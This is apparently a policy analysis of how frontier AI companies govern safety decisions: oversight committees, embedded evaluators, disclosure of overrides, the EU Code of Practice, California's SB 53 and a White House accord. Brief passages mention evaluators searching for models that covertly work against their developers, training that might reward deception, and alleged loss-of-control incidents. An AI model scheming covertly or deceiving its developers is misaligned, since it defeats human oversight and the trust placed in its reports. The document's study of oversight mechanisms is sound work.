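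The public record is also selective. Outsiders hear about pauses that companies announce, that they must disclose to investors, or that leak. They are less likely to hear about a committee's request for more testing if the chief executive refused it.

Pressure can also come from people with no formal role. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with his first essay calling for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The resignation may have influenced Anthropic more than any committee meeting that month, though Amodei may already have been planning the essay.

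None of Anthropic's pauses is known to have caused a conflict between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita imagines such a conflict over whether to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Amodei has publicly supported the delay in each case so far, so the trust's ability to insist on one against his wishes has not been tested.

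At the share sale, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. He has also written that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise such a situation and then act on it. A governance body could help him do both, but only if its members were willing to disagree with him and had the power to act on their disagreement.

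A dated record of a disagreement would be much better evidence of a body's authority than another pause. It would show what management planned to do, who objected, and whether the plan changed as a result. Even the disputed accounts of the test in India come closer to this than most of the 2026 announcements, because they identify the body that should have approved the test and describe what happened when nobody asked it to.

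## What outsiders can check

An outsider can easily confirm that an AI developer has a safety body, but almost never that management overruled it. The table lists six facts an assessor might want, from easiest to hardest to confirm.

| Fact | Best public source | Who controls the source |
|---|---|---|
| The body exists | Safety framework and its changelog | The company |
| Who sits on it | Announcements and share filings | The company, which is liable for serious errors in a filing |
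| What it may do | Safety framework. For OpenAI's board committee, also the agreements with two states | The company alone, except for the agreements |
| It considered a particular model | System card or Risk Report | The company |
| What it advised | Occasionally a system card, otherwise testimony or a leak | The company, or whoever speaks |
| Management overruled it | Testimony, leaks and court documents | Witnesses, journalists and courts |

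### From a name to a decision

A framework is good evidence that a body existed when the company published it, but it can go out of date. G42's online summary still describes a governance board that a committee has probably replaced. Google DeepMind's councils may still meet, but the company has not named them in a framework since February 2025. A changelog helps if it is specific, as when Anthropic recorded that fewer staff would receive the unredacted Risk Report. Microsoft's note that it had "adjusted" the timing of its assessments is too vague to help much. An assessor should keep a dated copy of each version, because a company can replace the file on its website.

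Outsiders can more easily find out who sits on a board committee than on a staff committee. Anthropic had to identify its directors when it sold shares, and OpenAI announced the members of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic does not name its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the current policy.

Outsiders can usually learn what a body may do only from the framework, which the company can rewrite. OpenAI's agreement with California is a rare exception because OpenAI cannot end it alone.

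System cards sometimes show that a governance body considered a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator on risk governance gives two examples. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer had overseen the decision on which level of safeguards the model needed. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model's thinking version reached the High threshold.

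The GPT-5 card discloses one of the group's conclusions. But a company writes its system card after deciding to release the model, and it chooses what to include. A model that a committee stops usually gets no card, so system cards would record many approvals and hardly any refusals even if refusals were common.

Outsiders depend on people who were there to learn about advice that management rejected. The main examples so far are Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC and the disputed accounts of the GPT-4 test in India. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce more evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are still allegations, but testing them may require OpenAI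 to show who knew about the incidents and what they did about them.

Outsiders can also hear from former employees. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The promise does not mention confidentiality agreements, which could still prevent someone from describing what happened at a particular meeting.

### What the published gradings measure

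*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages that support it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who doubts a score can check it against the company's own words.

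Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. In governance the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20, the widest gap in the study, so most companies could improve their governance sections a great deal by copying what competitors have already written. No company has yet written a good section on risk analysis, where the ceiling was only 28 per cent.

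The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, so at least seven of the twelve companies got no credit. Only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven companies also scored zero on involving internal audit.

The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure what companies' documents say rather than what the companies do. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with an excellent risk officer whom its framework never mentions would score zero on that criterion, while a company that described the post in detail but left it vacant for a year could score well.

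Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published new versions of their frameworks since the study came out in December 2025, and the changes to governance are mixed. Meta now has a Director of Alignment and Risk, which might earn it some credit on the risk officer criterion, while xAI has dropped the periodic audits that its risk owners used to carry out. The scores for OpenAI and Amazon are probably less out of date, since neither company is known to have published a new version.

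The Future of Life Institute's indicator compares eight companies with the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can sign to show they comply with EU law. The indicator summarises what each company has written about decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. The Institute found no framework for three of the eight, but recorded that one of them, Z.ai, had 20 to 30 technical staff on its safety teams.

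The indicator is especially useful for audits, because the word "audit" alone could mislead readers about what is checked. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI in this row mostly concern checks of security controls, such as whether a thief could copy a model's weights. An auditor could complete all of these checks without learning whether the RSO had approved a release or the SAG had objected to one.

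The summaries are less reliable on the details of who can decide what. One describes OpenAI's SSC as able to reverse decisions, but the Preparedness Framework gives that power to the board. Another treats Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as two bodies. The Anthropic entry uses version 2.2 of the policy and describes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as receiving decisions before the company proceeds. Under version 3.4, the board and the LTBT normally hear afterwards. The Institute's broader Index of summer 2026 is more recent, but its evidence ends on 3 June, before Anthropic and xAI published their current texts.

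### Anthropic's two outside checks

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review that go beyond the published documents: a review of a Risk Report by experts, and a check about once a year by a third party on whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

The experts receive the Report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their views on whether the Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether Anthropic was justified in what it removed from the public version. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

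Anthropic must commission an expert review when a Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the public version omits too much, so the executives cannot block a review by insisting that their redactions are minor.

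Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met this threshold, but the determination did not concern any single model, so it does not necessarily settle the condition on capability. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold, so if the next Report covered only that model and weaker ones, the company could argue that an outside review was optional. That argument would be awkward because the policy's plans for this threshold include outside review of Risk Reports, and the trustees can demand a review in any case.

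The annual check of procedures comes closer to examining the work of a governance body. The reviewer could ask for evidence that the chief executive and the RSO had approved a Report and promptly sent it to the directors and trustees. However, Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so the reviewer could confirm that the RSO had approved a model without considering whether the approval was sensible. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, and its rules on conflicts of interest cover the experts but not this reviewer.

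The most detailed expert review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report. METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

Anthropic gave a small METR team an internal review of the Report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

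METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the Report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on the survey, in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest likelihood they could choose was that this was unlikely within three months, defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

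Five employees initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but did not follow up in the same way with colleagues whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it published its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the Report. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

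METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments, even with people still choosing the research direction. This criticism proved important when, within seven months, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, partly because of its overall rate of progress.

METR could find the flaw in the survey because it had access to private evidence, but its findings concern the quality of the argument, not how Anthropic decided to accept it. The review does not establish whether the chief executive or the RSO, who had to approve the Report, had noticed the flaw. It also came too late to affect the launch. METR began in early March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, months after customers started using Opus 4.6.

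Anthropic could have prevented METR from publishing but did not, and it requested no redactions. METR carried out a larger investigation from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

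Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's first RSO, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying that details of what was speeding up research were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, but it leaves the public having to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

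### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei now wants the law to require them. By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the risks of models and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
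| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Test models and their safeguards | At an early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Look for models that covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment not yet fully agreed |
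| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest any outsider has. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, describes METR's team as having company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what was redacted.

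It is unclear whether this access includes governance records, such as the RSO's approvals or the papers that go to the board. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the company's decisions on building and deploying models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. To do that properly, they would need to see who approved what. But the staff who assess risks and draft the Reports may not see what the chief executive and the RSO say to each other afterwards. Anthropic also excludes legally privileged information, so the evaluators might never see, for example, a board discussion of a company lawyer's advice on whether a delay would breach a contract.

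OpenAI's assessors have less chance of seeing such records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* defines a separate technical task for each assessor. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce hope to do in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That could show whether a worrying result reached the SAG and what happened next.

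The rules on talking to staff would make it hard for an assessor to report a dispute it had heard about. Suppose an OpenAI researcher told Apollo that the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice. If OpenAI had not approved that researcher in advance, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

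Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. According to Mowshowitz, the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

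These pilots can still be valuable. Apollo might discover that OpenAI's training rewards deception, which would matter more than what most meeting minutes would reveal. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. An evaluator who cannot see those decisions will struggle to tell whether the findings influenced them.

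### Could a company publish an override?

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

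These reasons mostly concern technical information. A company could withhold all of it and still publish a record like this invented one: "The advisory group considered the model on 3 June. Two members recommended release and five recommended two more months of testing. The chief executive approved release on 5 June." Publishing this would embarrass the company, but it would not help anyone build a rival model or a weapon.

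Anthropic's policy lists four main grounds for redacting a Risk Report. The table applies them to a record of votes and overrides.

| Ground | Would it justify withholding the record? |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Rarely. A vote does not reveal how the model works |
| Public safety | Sometimes. An objection could point attackers to a weak safeguard, so the company might leave out the reason until it has fixed the problem |
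| Privacy | Only for names. The company can publish the numbers |
| Legal obligations | Sometimes, for example where a contract or a national security rule restricts what it may disclose |

A stronger objection is that publishing votes could change how committees behave. Members might hesitate to oppose a chief executive who can remove them if their votes will soon be public, or they might settle disputes privately and then vote unanimously. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and members still dissent regularly. But they serve longer terms than the SAG's members, who need reappointment every year. Publishing totals without names would reduce the problem, though colleagues in a group of seven might still guess who had objected.

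The timing of disclosure can also be sensitive. If a committee delays a model that the company has not announced, immediate disclosure would reveal the company's plans to competitors and might move its share price. The company could avoid this by reporting annual totals, for instance that its safety body had considered 14 models, objected to three and been overruled on one of them. These totals would include models that were never released.

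Companies already disclose facts of this kind voluntarily, as in the GPT-5 system card, or when a court asks, as in Kolter's testimony. Neither disclosure required describing how to build or attack a model.

A company could still leave an awkward case out of its annual total. An embedded evaluator could check the total against the committee's minutes and publish one sentence on whether the total was correct, keeping the minutes private. METR's team at Anthropic would need a few days and permission to read the minutes.

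## What laws and audits require of internal governance

Neither the European Union nor California requires an AI developer to have a governance body that can stop a release. The EU's Code of Practice sets out who in a company should be responsible for severe risks, and a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own governance arrangements. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that a board committee would oversee their safety controls, but nobody can enforce that promise.

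### Four kinds of responsibility in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes large cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice or in another way.

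The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's provisions on responsibility, which require signatories to define clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" and describe four kinds of responsibility.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Simpler option for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member |
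| Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product, and managers under them | None |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | One executive, with no stated ban on a second job |
| Assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside help as appropriate | The board checks periodically |

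This structure resembles the three lines of defence used in banks, with the board above them. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have met its duty to define responsibilities if it does everything in the middle column, as appropriate to its risks. A company can also divide the work differently if that suits its structure, so the table is not a legal minimum.

Frontier developers would find the rule on the monitoring executive the hardest to meet. Jared Kaplan, who was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, would not have qualified. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk might qualify, but only if the post counts as executive management. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

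The monitoring executive has no veto. The executive assesses risks and monitors how colleagues handle them, which is the ordinary role of a second line of defence.

### Who decides to go ahead

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must make them acceptable before going ahead. This can mean withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and then assessing the risks again.

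This rule goes further than most voluntary frameworks because it covers training and internal use as well as release. But the Code does not specify who must make the determination. A chief executive could make it alone, even after hearing a monitoring executive's objections.

The company also decides what counts as approval of its framework. In the Code, a framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals required "under the applicable governance procedures". The company writes those procedures, so it can require just one signature.

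The Code is more specific about resources than the Seoul commitments. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities, in proportion to the risk. The Code sets no minimum, but a regulator could ask how much computing power the safety testers had.

The Code also commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, and giving risk assessors enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. A bonus for launching on time would work against the second example. These examples are only indicators of a good culture, so a company could lack one without breaking the Code.

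### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework and of any update within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Signatories must publish a summary, without sensitive commercial information, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

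The AI Office may know things about governance bodies that nobody else outside the companies does. If Google DeepMind follows the Code, for instance, it has to tell the AI Office who is responsible for what, even though its public framework refers only to a "governance function".

A signatory must also submit a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, though the AI Office can allow a short delay if it receives an interim version. In the report, the signatory must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk management so it can show them to the AI Office on request. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed its own framework and list any departures and the reasons for them.

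A chief executive's rejection of a safety group's advice would surely count as a key decision, so the AI Office could learn of it by asking, while everyone else has to wait for testimony or a leak. But the Code does not explicitly require companies to record dissent, so a company could describe the decision accurately without mentioning that most of the group had opposed it.

The effect of these duties depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads what companies send it. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, a manageable number. But when the Commission published the Code, they warned that the office needed many more staff and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

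### What California makes companies publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, including affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

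*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure that the company carries out the rest. Another is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

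SB 53 has no list of roles like the EU's. A developer with no safety committee could comply by writing that its chief executive reviews the test results and decides. That would at least specify who makes the final decision, which several existing frameworks do not.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

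For the smallest company covered, a 1 million dollar fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is trivial. Fines for several violations could add up, and if a court found that a company had broken its own safety rules, the damage to its reputation might hurt it more than the fine. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars in an earlier version of the bill and dropped its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

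#### The reward for vague promises

The law holds companies to their own words, so a company takes on more legal risk when it writes its framework more precisely. Suppose a company's safety committee votes against launching a model and the chief executive launches it anyway. The legal consequences depend on how the framework describes the committee.

| Wording of the framework | Under SB 53 | Under the EU Code |
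|---|---|---|
| "Release requires the committee's approval" | The company has broken its framework and can be fined | A departure that the company must list in its next assessment |
| "The committee advises the chief executive, who decides" | No breach | No breach, if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable |
| "We maintain appropriate internal governance" | Hard to prove a breach | Arguably too vague to count as defining clear responsibilities |

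In California, a cautious lawyer would recommend the third sentence, and xAI's governance section is close to it. The attorney general could object that such a sentence doesn't describe a company's governance practices at all and that publishing it is a violation. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may indicate how aggressively the state is willing to act.

A company can also change a precise promise before breaking it. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. A chief executive could therefore try to remove the committee's right to approve launches, launch a model the next day and publish the new text weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied at launch. Either way, the company would have to justify the change publicly, and few companies would want to say they made it because the committee was about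 to refuse approval.

#### Protection for people who saw the decision

SB 53 may do more for governance bodies through its whistleblower rules. These cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and many members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law can tell the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure.

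The law would protect a committee member who reported that the chief executive had launched a model without an approval the framework required. If the framework allowed the chief executive to overrule the committee, however, doing so would not be a violation, and the member would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. That is much harder to show when test results are inconclusive.

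Large developers must also let these employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on any investigation and share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the law doesn't forbid this.

This provision is the only one in SB 53 that guarantees directors a particular kind of safety information, and they receive it only if an employee first reports a concern. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which will give outsiders a rough idea of how often employees report concerns.

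### Audits required by law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California also legislated on AI auditors in 2026, a year after removing the audit requirement from SB 53.

Companies decide whether to undergo voluntary checks, a weakness that compulsory audits could fix. What an audit reveals about governance depends on what the auditor tests. If a framework requires a committee to approve each release, an auditor can ask for the approvals and compare their dates with the launch dates. But the auditor can confirm only that someone reviewed the risk if the framework just assigns the review to an appropriate function.

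An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own rules will tend to pass a company with weak rules. For example, a developer would pass easily if its chief executive decided everything and its framework said so. An audit could fault that arrangement only if the law set a standard for internal governance, as the EU Code does with its four responsibilities.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

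OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU Code requires.

It names one body that the Preparedness Framework does not, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. This subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its board exercises "systemic risk oversight" of them. This fits the EU's preference for oversight at board level. But OpenAI does not give the Irish directors a right to approve or halt a release, and it does not say who they are or what happens if they disagree with management in San Francisco. As the legal provider, the Irish company might be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe, but its parent could presumably replace directors who tried.

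The Code accepts a "suitable independent body" instead of a board committee but does not define how independent it must be. A subsidiary's board made up of OpenAI executives would be a poor candidate.

OpenAI gives more detail about how the document is changed. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with reasons within 30 days.

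The committee is therefore shown important changes, which the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee, but it still has no right to approve them. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve an integrated framework. If this is that framework, OpenAI has reduced the committee's role from approving it to receiving a presentation.

The new document adds little about releases. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels, and it writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not say who approves it. For more on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that leaves those decisions to management.

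That reference could matter in court because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. If OpenAI skipped the Safety Advisory Group's review before a launch, the attorney general could argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework because the new document refers to it. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only background and that the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary.

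Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which raises the same problem. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic promises the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Unless the compliance framework repeats or incorporates that promise, Anthropic might not violate the duty to comply by breaking it. If Anthropic broke the promise but publicly claimed to have kept it, the claim could still be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

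Companies can have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, go beyond legal requirements and change as the science does. A company may also be more willing to experiment with a new committee or threshold if a mistake can't lead to a fine. But regulators may be unable to enforce the more ambitious promises.

### The White House Accord

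On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump considers it "morally binding".

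IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company will have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
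4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the process, receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer goes beyond SB 53, which does not require a board committee. The outside auditor would also report to the directors, giving them a source of information besides the executives. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not promise its Safety and Security Committee anything similar.

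The committee's task is to see that problems get fixed, but the accord gives it no stated power to hold back a model until they are. The audit covers only controls, monitoring and detection, so the auditor could finish it without asking who approved the last release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

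On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
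| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The promise about the board committee is the weakest of these because it only commits a company to aim for a date, so the company can miss the date without breaking the promise. A single meeting would also show only that the committee exists.

Some of the accord's signatories had much of this in place before the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic had board committees on safety, though OpenAI's belongs to the nonprofit. METR's team inside Anthropic might count as the outside evaluator. For these two companies, the accord's main effect could be to give their existing committees a regular outside report.

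The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four layers into law. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the time of the companies' January deadlines.

### Should the law require a veto?

Legislators have reasons not to prescribe an internal safety committee. The members of a committee created only to satisfy a statute might never use its power. Companies also differ too much for one design to suit them all. A rule written for OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiary would make little sense at Google, where the lab belongs to a listed company with its own board.

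The law can still strengthen a veto that a company has chosen to create. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own committee risked mainly its reputation. In California it now also risks a fine, and the committee's members can go to the attorney general. In the EU it would have to explain its decision to a regulator that can ask for the records. These rules protect a strong committee better than a weak one, because a company can ignore a purely advisory body without violating its own commitments.

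A small change to SB 53 would give companies less reason to be vague without forcing any of them to adopt a veto. The state could require each framework to identify, by job title or committee name, who can refuse a release and who can overrule that refusal. A company whose chief executive holds both powers could comply by saying so. Google DeepMind would have to identify its "governance function", and xAI would have to identify who decides that a risk is acceptable.
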